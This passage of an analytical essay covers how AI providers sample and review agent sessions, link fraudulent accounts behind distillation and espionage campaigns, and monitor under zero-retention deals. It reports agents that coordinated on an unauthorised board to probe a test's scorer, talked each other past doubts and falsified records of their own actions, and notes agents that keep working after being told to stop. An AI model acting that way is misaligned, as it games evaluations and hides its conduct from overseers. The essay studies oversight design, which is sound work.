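But the 5,000 sessions set aside for human readers would alone use half of the provider's review budget, and covering all five giants would take 25,000 sessions. If people read only 50 of the 5,000, as Anthropic's researchers do, they would find about seven violations unless the provider could rank the sessions well.

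Reading each session once, at the end, is cheap but happens too late to stop the agent. If Sonnet instead reread the session after each of 50 equal steps, it would read 2.55 million tokens in total, which would cost about $5.10 at full price. Caching, which lets the model reuse text it has already processed, would cut this to about $0.50 if the steps followed each other within five minutes. Monitoring agents as they work would then cost about 2.4 times as much as reading each session once.

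A proper investigation costs far more. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days that researchers for METR, the AI evaluator, spent at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident. They used about $400,000 of free API credits on an investigation that covered roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, or about $300 per transcript. They had to leave much of the reading to AI reviewers, and sometimes took a while to catch the reviewers' errors. One reviewer missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

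### Why a thousand sessions can be worth twenty

If the provider can't read every session, it has to sample. It may learn less from a very large customer's sessions than it would expect from their number, because many of them use the same model with the same instructions and tools. If the instructions contain a mistake, every session that uses them starts with that mistake.

OpenAI built a test to measure how readily its models would break into computer systems while attempting the same kind of hacking tasks. This tendency could fall by more than a factor of 100 when a model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT.

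Statisticians measure the similarity between two sessions from one set-up with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any two sessions, and 1 if every session from a set-up has the same result. Suppose reviewers read m sessions from one set-up and the variance of individual results is σ². If the sessions were independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different sessions, so the variance becomes:

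[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] ÷ m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets on the right, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is called the design effect. Dividing the number of sessions by it gives the number of independent sessions that would be equally informative. For 1,000 sessions and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 50.95, so the sessions are as informative as about 20 independent ones. Reading more sessions hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent sessions can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here.

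The provider can do much better by spreading the same 1,000 reviews across more set-ups:

| Set-ups | Sessions from each | Design effect | Equivalent independent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50.95 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 5.95 | 168 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.45 | 690 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.20 | 833 |

The last row's design effect matches the 20% that EU auditors add when they sample in two stages.

The formula applies when reviewers read sessions from a few set-ups and draw conclusions about the rest. If a provider only wants to know how one set-up is behaving now, 1,000 random sessions from it still count as a sample of 1,000. But the provider can learn little from them about the customer's other agents, or about the same agents after their instructions change.

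The value of 0.05 is an assumption, and the provider would have to estimate ρ from its own reviews. Even when ρ is low, one violation makes others from the same set-up much more likely. If 0.01% of sessions break the rules on average and ρ is 0.05, then once reviewers find a violation, another session from the same set-up has about a 5% chance of being a violation too, which is 500 times the average rate. Reading 20 more sessions from that set-up would turn up one more violation on average. Reviewers should therefore read them before returning to random sampling, as card fraud investigators check other transactions on a compromised card.

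### Common faults and rare conditions

Similarity between sessions makes some faults easy to find. If an instruction makes an agent overstep in every session, the first review will show it. If the agent oversteps in half of sessions, five reviews have a 97% chance of including at least one case. A fault that appears only in unusual conditions is much harder to find. If one session in 10,000 meets those conditions, 1,000 random reviews have less than a one-in-ten chance of including it, even though every session has the same fault.

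The Hugging Face incident depended on conditions of this kind. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

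OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model. They were trying to find out how the test was scored, on the mistaken assumption that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They could already produce answers it would have accepted.

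Besides making the same mistake, these agents shared discoveries, gave each other work and sometimes talked each other out of their doubts. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. The design effect treats ρ as fixed, but agents that communicate can become more alike over time. A sample that shows no problems in the morning might therefore be weak evidence about the same agents that evening. Some agents, though, recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

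If someone had been reviewing random sessions, they could have found the board. Suppose OpenAI launched 40,000 agents. About 50 were using the board within a few hours of its first message, so reviewers would have needed to check about 2,400 random sessions for a 95% chance of including one of those agents. By the end, 3% of the agents had used the board, so 100 sessions would have been enough.

A reviewer might still have misunderstood what it was reading. In the METR investigation, an AI reviewer played down one agent's deceptive action, partly because other agents had approved it. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also falsified the record of its own actions, though only in small experiments. A provider therefore needs its own record of what agents do, stored where the agents can't change it. It should also review any files or message systems that a customer's agents share,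 because no single session shows the whole exchange.

Suppose a provider reviews 1,000 of a giant customer's sessions in a week, and the customer runs 50 set-ups. Reviewing five sessions from each set-up would take 250 reviews and probably catch any fault that affects at least half of a set-up's sessions. The provider could use most of the other 750 on sessions with unusual conditions that are easy to detect, such as repeated failures, very long runs or refused permissions. If such sessions made up 1% of the customer's traffic but contained 93% of its violations, 750 reviews of them would find about seven violations, compared with less than 0.1 if the 750 were chosen at random. If they made up 22% of the traffic instead, like the unsolved tasks in ExploitGym, 750 reviews would find only about 0.3. Some reviews should stay random, because the provider can only target conditions it already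 suspects.

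## Misuse spread across many small accounts

A provider can review a very large customer closely only if it knows which sessions belong to that customer. Someone who opens thousands of accounts can send as much traffic as a big company while each account looks like an ordinary small customer. Other abusers do serious harm with very little traffic. Anthropic has published cases of both kinds.

### The distillation campaigns

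AI companies often use distillation, training one model on another's answers, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its response) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

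Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Individual requests could look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any business might send. The prompt became suspicious only because variations of it, all aimed at the same narrow skill, arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

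Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Alibaba's was the largest, with over 151 million exchanges from May to July. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic had reported 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The figures may differ because the campaign sped up over the summer, or because Anthropic had traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba by September.

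Dividing the exchanges by the number of accounts shows how ordinary many of the accounts would have looked:

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarding its own customers' requests | 5,380 | 300,000 | 10 days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 400,000 | 20 days | 13 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 days | 26 |
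| Alibaba, busiest day | 3,500 | 3 million | 1 day | 860 |

A person who uses Claude for work could easily send 26 requests a day. Few people would type 860, but a coding agent could send that many while working through a few tasks.

### What the accused companies said

In February, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax didn't immediately respond to requests for comment, Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. TechInformed found no public response from them either. In July, after a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model, the company said that K3's performance came from original improvements to its architecture, DW (2026) reports. That explanation doesn't address whether Moonshot sent Claude the requests.

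In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations as lacking any evidence and said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. Alibaba had not commented when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who considers the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. SenseTime is one of the seven companies Anthropic named in September.

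Fortune (2026) connects the February accusation to a wider argument about what counts as fraud and what is standard industry practice. The false accounts are easier to judge than the requests, since an honest customer has little reason to use a false identity. But Anthropic describes its evidence without publishing the underlying account records, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

The NSA, CISA and FBI supported much of Anthropic's account in September 2026. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies believe these companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. At least one detail can't be right, because the advisory lists Claude Sonnet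 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, and that model came out in September 2025.

According to the agencies, the companies divided their requests among several providers so that no single provider would see the whole campaign. The agencies advise providers to compare findings with each other, with cloud platforms and with the routers that pass requests on. They also recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than their price would suggest. Judging by the table above, these checks would catch Alibaba's accounts on their busiest day but could easily miss Moonshot's.

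### Serious harm from little traffic

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins. Claude did 80% to 90% of the practical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

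At its busiest, the group made thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of requests or the number of accounts. Even if 5,000 of those requests had each been a separate session, they would have been only 0.05% of one giant customer's weekly traffic at the invented provider.

Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the group worked for some time before its sustained activity led Anthropic to detect it. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and informed the authorities and some of the affected organisations. It then improved its classifiers for hacking and began developing ways to detect such attacks earlier.

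Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, including schools, hospitals, energy companies and government agencies.

The operators took students' personal data from an education-technology company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia, and gained access to a retailer's live systems. Anthropic believes the operators probably lived in the Chinese city of Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates.

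The agents kept working while their operators were away, and saved records let each session continue from the last. Thirteen agents collected material on a schedule. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts or requests were involved, or how it discovered the operation. It banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity.

In another case from the same report, a reseller's customer used Claude to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The research could help people weaken such viruses or make them more dangerous, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher meant any harm. The same reseller account carried tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a random review would probably have turned up someone else's work.

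By contrast, a network of deceptive dating apps sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks and reached at least 25,000 people, but few people would rank these cases by message count.

### How accounts become one entity

A provider links accounts by looking for details that separate customers would rarely share. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing. It also compared IP addresses, other signs of shared infrastructure and request metadata. Some of that metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek or matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms.

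If account A shares a payment card with account B, and B shares a server with C, the provider can treat all three as one entity, even though A and C share nothing directly. It can then add up their sessions and alerts and judge the total as it would for a single customer of that size. Linking accounts requires stored records, so sessions under zero data retention are harder to link.

A detail shared by two accounts is stronger evidence that they are connected when unrelated customers rarely share it. Suppose 20,000 of the invented provider's one million small accounts secretly belong to one group. The million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, and the group's accounts form about 200 million of those, or one in 2,500. If pairs inside the group share a detail 1,000 times as often as other pairs do, finding it in two accounts raises the odds that both belong to the group from 1:2,500 to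 1:2.5, a probability of 29%. A second, equally telling detail raises the odds to 400:1.

The second step assumes that the details are independent. Colleagues in one office may share both an internet connection and working hours, so those two matches together are much weaker evidence than the multiplication implies.

Linking accounts can also make a weak signal useful. Suppose a classifier for distillation flags 0.1% of ordinary sessions and 0.2% of the group's. At ten sessions a week, an account in the group would set off an alert about every 50 weeks and an ordinary account about every 100, which is too rarely to tell them apart. But the group would produce 400 alerts a week, compared with the 200 expected from the same number of ordinary sessions, and chance alone would almost never cause a difference that large.

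### The cost of wrong links

Because links form chains, even a very low error rate can cause trouble. If a matching rule wrongly links one unrelated pair in ten million, it creates about 50,000 false links and ties roughly 95,000 small customers to a stranger. At two pairs in a million, it creates a million false links, or two per account on average. If those links fall at random, the share of accounts that end up in one enormous false entity, S, satisfies:

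S = 1 − e^(−2S)

The solution is about 0.80, so the provider would mistake 80% of its small customers for a single customer. In practice, false links would probably cluster around offices, universities and shared networks, producing many smaller false groups instead of one large one.

A more careful rule can still include many innocent people. If it finds all 20,000 of the group's accounts but also includes 1% of the other 980,000, the entity has 29,800 accounts. Banning them all would cut off 9,800 innocent customers, about a third of the total.

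Published cases show how easily investigators could draw the wrong conclusion from linked accounts. Unrelated customers' requests passed through the same reseller networks as the distillation traffic. Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linking those accounts could have led investigators to blame the wrong company. In another case, Anthropic correctly linked nine accounts to a Russian group that was developing software for attack drones, but the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

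Failing to link related accounts also lets misuse continue. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another pool of accounts. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a network instead of banning its accounts individually. This makes enforcement more effective, but a wrong identification does more damage.

A provider can limit the harm from wrongly linking accounts by requiring less evidence for a review than for a ban. Reading a few sessions from a wrongly linked account intrudes on the customer's privacy but doesn't interrupt its work. Before banning the account, the provider could look for evidence in its sessions or let the customer prove its identity. Anthropic can require identity checks when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to complete them. Honest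 customers who don't want to share identity documents would still lose access.

### Two review rules and 20,000 accounts

The group of 20,000 accounts is 2% of the invented provider's small customers. At ten sessions per account, it sends 200,000 sessions a week, or 0.2% of all traffic. If the group were a single customer, it would be five times the size of a mid-sized one and rank sixth, behind the five giants. Suppose each of its sessions, like the data-analyst request, looks harmless when read alone.

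If the provider divides its 10,000 reviews in proportion to traffic, about 20 will cover the group, almost certainly on 20 different accounts. Reviewers will pass all 20. They would be more likely to catch the misuse if they compared sessions, because small customers get about 1,000 reviews and 20 of those would be variations on the same request.

Alerts wouldn't help much either, because the group would look unusually well behaved. The classifiers from the payments comparison wrongly flag 0.1% of clean sessions, so the group would set off about 200 alerts a week. An average set of 20,000 small accounts would set off about 2,000, because about 1% of their sessions break the rules.

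Suppose one in 1,000 of the group's sessions is part of a break-in that a reviewer would recognise. Twenty reviews a week have only a 2% chance of including one of those sessions in a given week. The chance rises to about 65% over a year, but that may be too late to help many of the organisations under attack.

If the provider reviews only its five largest customers, it will never read any of the group's sessions. It will also miss the 140,000 weekly violations by mid-sized and small customers. It will find about one violation a week among the giants, compared with 14 or 15 under the proportional rule. But each giant will get 2,000 reviews instead of 1,000. If none of those reviews finds a violation, the upper bound on that giant's violation rate falls from 0.3% to 0.15%.

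Linking the accounts changes the result only under some rules:

| Review rule | Reviews of the group before linking | Reviews after linking |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to traffic | 20, spread over about 20 customers | 20, all from one customer |
| Five largest customers only | 0 | 0 |
| Ten largest customers, divided equally | 0 | 1,000 |

Under the proportional rule, linking the accounts doesn't change how many reviews the group gets, but the provider learns more from them. One clean review of a separate account leaves an upper bound of 95% on that account's violation rate, while 20 clean reviews of one entity lower the bound to 14%. Reviewers would also know to read the 20 sessions together and would probably notice the same request in all of them.

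The group ranks sixth, so it still gets no reviews if the provider reviews only the top five. To avoid depending on such cut-offs, a provider could reserve a few reviews for newly linked entities of any size. Reviewing ten sessions from each of 20 entities would use 2% of the budget, and ten should be enough to show whether supposedly separate customers are sending variations of one request.

### Campaigns that nobody detected

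Anthropic can publish only the campaigns it detects, and it chose the cases in its September report because they were notable and new, not typical. So we can't use the report to estimate what share of misuse comes from groups of small accounts. Accounts that share few details are also the hardest to link, so the published campaigns may be the clumsier ones. A well-hidden group would appear in Anthropic's figures, if at all, as thousands of unrelated small customers.

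The cases don't show which detection method works best. Sustained activity exposed the 2025 espionage campaign. In one of the biology cases, a single blocked request led investigators to a platform serving dozens of researchers. A tip from an outside group exposed a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Nobody can calculate a method's success rate without knowing how many campaigns it missed. Anthropic also seldom reports how long a campaign ran before it was detected.

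A search that includes harmless activity gives a better idea of how common a problem is. Anthropic examined 30 days of use associated with adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 biology research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. But the search covered only activity that Anthropic could connect to those institutions.

Providers could estimate the number of undetected campaigns by comparing their findings, much as biologists estimate an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many were caught both times. Suppose one provider detects 20 campaigns that use several companies' models, another detects 15, and ten are on both lists. If the two providers search independently, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain undetected. If the providers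 share leads, as the US agencies recommend, more campaigns will appear on both lists and the estimate will be too low. Each provider would therefore have to record the campaigns it had found before sharing leads.

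## The 2026 dispute over keeping enterprise customers' data

A provider can link accounts and compare sessions only if somebody keeps the records, and zero data retention (ZDR) agreements largely prevent that. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both decided that checking each request separately was no longer enough for their strongest models. They then had to agree with their ZDR customers on who should keep the records.

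### From zero retention to a 30-day rule

Until June 2026, businesses that Anthropic had approved for zero data retention (ZDR) could use its API without Anthropic storing the content. This also covered products such as Claude Code when they ran on the business's API key, and Anthropic later extended it to Claude Code on Enterprise plans. OpenAI keeps API customers' prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can opt out.

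Anthropic changed its terms on June 9 for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines covered models as those that create elevated risk if misused. Anthropic would keep prompts and responses from these models for at least 30 days, then delete them unless a safety investigation or the law required otherwise. Customers could keep zero data retention (ZDR) for older models. A customer that wanted to use covered models and keep ZDR for older ones had to separate the two, for example by turning on retention in only one workspace of its Anthropic account.

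The rule didn't affect consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. If a customer reached Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stayed with the cloud company.

Banks, health care providers and law firms could not adopt the new models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. On August 19, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which would look for patterns across interactions while keeping zero data retention. OpenAI said, without naming Anthropic, that some recent models had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content. Early customers were already testing the system, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

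A day later, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses keep the required records in their own cloud storage, according to *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic announced the plan on September 1 as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* (PYMNTS) describes it as a response to business customers' concerns about how Anthropic would store and review their information.

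EFS wasn't ready, so Anthropic temporarily let eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR for internal business applications. The classifiers that check each request kept running, and Anthropic reserved the right to end the arrangement if it saw misuse. But for nearly twelve weeks, some customers could use these models without the cross-session monitoring that Anthropic had said in June it needed. Commercial pressure probably contributed to the decision, since Mowshowitz listed trouble over retention as one reason for Anthropic's slow third quarter. Anthropic may also have judged that approved companies using the models internally posed less risk.

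Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on November 23 that businesses could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes the release as a public beta. It is available through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, with Microsoft to follow.

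OpenAI had promised to start its rollout and share a technical white paper in September. The phased rollout to API customers began on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective. OpenAI now refers developers to one of the white paper's appendices, so the paper exists too.

### Why providers want the records

Both companies base their case on misuse that is visible only across many requests, like the espionage campaign described above. Anthropic adds that it needs stored traffic to notice when someone is using a business customer's stolen credentials.

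OpenAI also wants to catch agents that keep working after a user tells them to stop. A monitor that reads only the agent's latest step could easily miss this, because the order to stop may have come much earlier.

The companies therefore disagreed less about monitoring than about who should hold the evidence, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argued in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). In his view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider only the alert. About a week later, Anthropic also announced a design in which the customer holds the case.

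It's harder to judge how much retention helps with the customers in dispute. The distillation campaigns ran mostly through fraudulent accounts and resellers, whereas ZDR goes to businesses that the provider has approved. Stolen credentials are the most obvious way for an outsider to misuse such an account, but when Anthropic announced EFS, it didn't report how many thefts there had been or how many it had found only because it had kept the records.

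### Why customers object

Some customers must keep information secret, even from a supplier. Regulated businesses told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. Their staff already have the training and clearance to review this material, so they wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own employees.

Contracts are another obstacle. When a company lets a new supplier store its data, it may have to notify all its customers and update its agreements with them. It also has to check that the supplier meets its internal rules for storing and auditing sensitive data.

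Stored records can also be stolen. Thirty days of records from one of the invented provider's giants would cover about 43 million sessions, and a provider that held such records for every customer would be an attractive target. If each customer holds its own records, a single break-in exposes only that customer's, though some customers will have weaker security than the provider.

For many customers, the obstacle was probably the extra work and risk rather than an outright legal ban. CX Today reports that storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the EU's data protection law, GDPR, but GDPR lets a company use a supplier to process personal data under a suitable contract. OpenAI also accepts protected health information under its own retention options if the customer has signed its healthcare agreement.

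Moving the records to the customer doesn't satisfy everyone. Popular AI argues that customers are still forced to keep a copy, wherever they store it. Convective doubts that most compliance teams take "zero retention" to mean 30 days of encrypted records in their own storage. A law firm that had promised its clients to keep no copies would break that promise no matter who owned the server, and a court might order it to hand the records over.

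### How the two systems work

Both systems add a second stage to the classifiers that already check each request. Convective describes how PSP works, drawing on OpenAI's developer guide. If a classifier flags an interaction, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own Amazon or Microsoft storage, where they expire after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index entry showing where the record is, but no copy. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and raise an alert if they find one.

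With EFS, the customer's prompts and responses go into its own cloud storage, and automated systems analyse a rolling window of that traffic. They check for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or hacking capabilities, and for stolen or leaked credentials. When they detect a possible threat, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. According to Pogorelec, the customer's security team can retrieve the case from storage or feed it into its existing alert software. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the sessions in its own records.

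| Step | OpenAI's PSP with ZDR | Anthropic's EFS with all options on |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the content? | Customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage | Customer's Amazon or Google storage |
| Who holds the keys? | Customer can add a key that OpenAI doesn't have | Customer |
| What do automated systems read? | Each interaction, then stored ones that a classifier flagged or a rule sampled | Each interaction, then a rolling window of stored traffic |
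| Who receives the alert? | Customer gets all of it, OpenAI gets its category and severity | Customer |
| Who can read the content? | Customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | Customer |
| Who can suspend the account? | OpenAI | Anthropic, or possibly the cloud company if it runs the safeguards |

PSP apparently stores much less than EFS. If all the steps of an attack look harmless, PSP stores them only by chance. Suppose PSP samples each interaction independently, with a one in 100 chance of storing it. If a pattern depends on two particular interactions, the chance that PSP stores both is one in 10,000. EFS would have both, provided the customer hadn't deleted either. Sampling matters less for long campaigns, since PSP would still store about 50 of 5,000 similar requests. OpenAI could avoid much of the problem by sampling whole sessions, which would keep an attack's steps together.

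Customers can influence which records are available to either system. Convective reports that OpenAI's customers must not set their storage to delete records early. OpenAI could use its index to detect missing records. The Stack reports that EFS customers store data under their own retention policies. If a customer kept records for only a week, the monitor couldn't connect two steps of an attack that were ten days apart.

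Customers can adopt only part of EFS, because Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options. A business could keep its own records and still let Anthropic's reviewers read flagged sessions, which would preserve more of Anthropic's oversight than adopting all of EFS.

OpenAI can also retain content itself. After giving written notice, it can stop a particular customer from using a model with ZDR. Under Private Retention, OpenAI then stores encrypted content on its own infrastructure, and nobody reviews it unless the law requires it. If OpenAI reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead use Safety Retention, which lets its staff read content that the classifiers have flagged. This lets OpenAI look closely at a suspicious customer, but the notice would also warn an abuser to stop or move elsewhere.

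### What the provider still learns

OpenAI learns what kind of activity triggered an alert and how severe it seems. It can use this to decide whether to act against the account but can't read the session to check whether the alert is correct. In the payments comparison, only 8% of a giant's alerts were real violations. PSP's alerts should be more precise because they draw on several interactions, but some will still be wrong.

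If OpenAI asks a customer to share a session and the customer refuses, the refusal is only weak evidence of a violation, because a bank or a law firm often has a legitimate reason to refuse. Suppose 8% of alerts are real, and customers agree to share 60% of innocent sessions but only 10% of sessions with real violations. A refusal would then raise the probability of a violation from 8% to about 16%, so most refusals would still come from innocent customers.

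It's less clear what Anthropic learns. With fully automated review, flags go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. When Anthropic announced EFS, it didn't say whether it would also receive each flag's category or even a count of flags. It probably still receives the results of its ordinary classifiers, as it did under earlier ZDR agreements, so it would know when individual requests from an account triggered them. But it might learn about patterns across sessions, its original reason for requiring retention, only if the customer chose to report them.

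Anthropic may learn even less when a cloud company runs the safeguards. Pogorelec reports that for Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company operates the safeguards and all of the data stays within its environment. Anthropic would then depend on Amazon or Google for any information about alerts, and the cloud company might have to suspend the customer itself. This could affect a lot of traffic, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces. Cloud customers who use a version of Anthropic's own platform on AWS wouldn't be affected.

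EFS could also hide an intermediary's users from Anthropic. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, welcomed the system because its customers' data and identities would never leave its control. If one of those customers misused the agent, Anthropic would need Cognition to identify the customer and deal with it.

### What happens to the review budget

Suppose three of the hypothetical provider's five giant customers and 200 of its 1,000 medium-sized ones start reviewing their own sessions. Together they send 38% of all traffic and, if they break the rules as often as others of their size, have about 11,000 violations a week. If the provider divides its 10,000 reviews in proportion to traffic, it could move 3,800 of them to other customers.

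The provider's results would then seem to improve. Random reviews of the remaining 62 million sessions would find about 22 violations a week, up from 14 or 15, because the customers it no longer reviewed had relatively low violation rates. But if violations at those customers rose tenfold, to 110,000 a week, the provider's reviews would show no change. The 3,800 reviews it used to do of their sessions would have found about 11 violations a week instead of one, and the provider would probably have noticed.

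On the other hand, the customers could read far more than the provider can. With the classifier from the payments comparison, one giant gets about 10,900 alerts a week, more than the provider's whole budget could cover. If each took 15 minutes, the giant would need about 68 full-time reviewers, costing about $270,000 a week. The real number should be much lower, because EFS looks only for serious misuse and may combine several sessions in one case. Still, the customer has to staff the queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A customer that doesn't want to pay for enough reviewers could leave some alerts unread.

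Storage would cost almost nothing by comparison. If sessions averaged 100,000 tokens, 30 days of a giant customer's records would take up about 17 terabytes and cost roughly $400 a month at typical cloud prices.

Customers also know things that an outside reviewer can't find in a session. A customer's security team can ask whether an employee had permission to test a server, or whether an agent was supposed to delete the files it deleted. The team could probably dismiss many false alarms in a minute or two. When agents exceed their instructions, the customer may be the better reviewer because it knows what it wanted them to do.

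Customers will mostly read what the system flags. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced the two systems, neither asked customers to review a random sample of the remaining sessions. Without such a review, nobody would find out what the classifiers missed. PSP's sampling rule should help, because the automated systems also receive some interactions that no classifier flagged. But those systems may miss the same violations as the classifiers did.

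The provider also loses the reviewers' verdicts that it would use to measure and improve its classifiers. Pogorelec reports that content customers store under EFS isn't available for training models or classifiers. Changes in the number of alerts also become hard to interpret. If a giant's alerts rose from 10,900 a week to nearly 21,000, the classifier's false-alarm rate might have doubled, or violations might have risen twelvefold. Reading 20 of the alerts would normally be enough to tell, because about one would be a real violation if the classifier had got worse, compared with about ten if misuse had increased.

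Customers could send back a verdict on each alert without sharing any content. The provider could then measure precision again, but only if the verdicts were honest. If a giant customer dismissed half of its 900 correctly flagged violations as false alarms, the provider would calculate a precision of 4% instead of 8%. It might then raise the alert threshold for that customer, which would get even less scrutiny despite having hidden violations.

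### Attacks on several customers at once

Suppose a thief steals keys from 20 companies, each of which normally gets about two alerts a week for attempted hacking, and the thief's activity adds two more at each company. No single company is likely to find this unusual, since a company that averages two alerts a week would get four or more by chance about one week in seven. But the total across all 20 companies would double from 40 to 80, which would almost never happen by chance.

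OpenAI could notice the increase because it receives the category of each alert. If Anthropic's flags go only to customers, nobody would automatically see the total. Cloud companies could add up the alerts on their own platforms, but the thief might spread the activity across Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own API. The US agencies' advice to share findings about distillation with cloud platforms would therefore help here too.

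Customers could also compare alerts among themselves. The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, one of the groups that worked with Anthropic on EFS, includes the heads of information security at the largest US banks. Such a group might well spot an attack on several banks, but not one that spread the same activity across a bank, a hospital and a retailer.

A provider could solve much of this by collecting only how many alerts of each kind every customer had received, and when, but not what anyone had typed. Some customers might still object, because a sudden rise in security alerts could reveal a break-in that a company hadn't yet announced.

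### Why a customer might not report what it finds

A customer's willingness to act depends partly on who is harmed. It has strong reason to stop a thief who is using its account, and it will want to fix an agent that has deleted the customer's own database. In either case it might not tell the provider, but the misuse would probably end.

The customer's interests are different when its agent has broken into another company's systems. Reporting the incident could lead to a lawsuit, a regulatory investigation or the loss of a model the customer's business depends on. The customer could instead fix the fault without telling the victim.

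The problem is even worse if the customer's managers approved the misuse, such as collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. The flag would then go to the people responsible, who would learn which requests to change to avoid another. Both providers reduce this risk by offering their systems only to customers they consider eligible, but a department in a reputable company can still act dishonestly.

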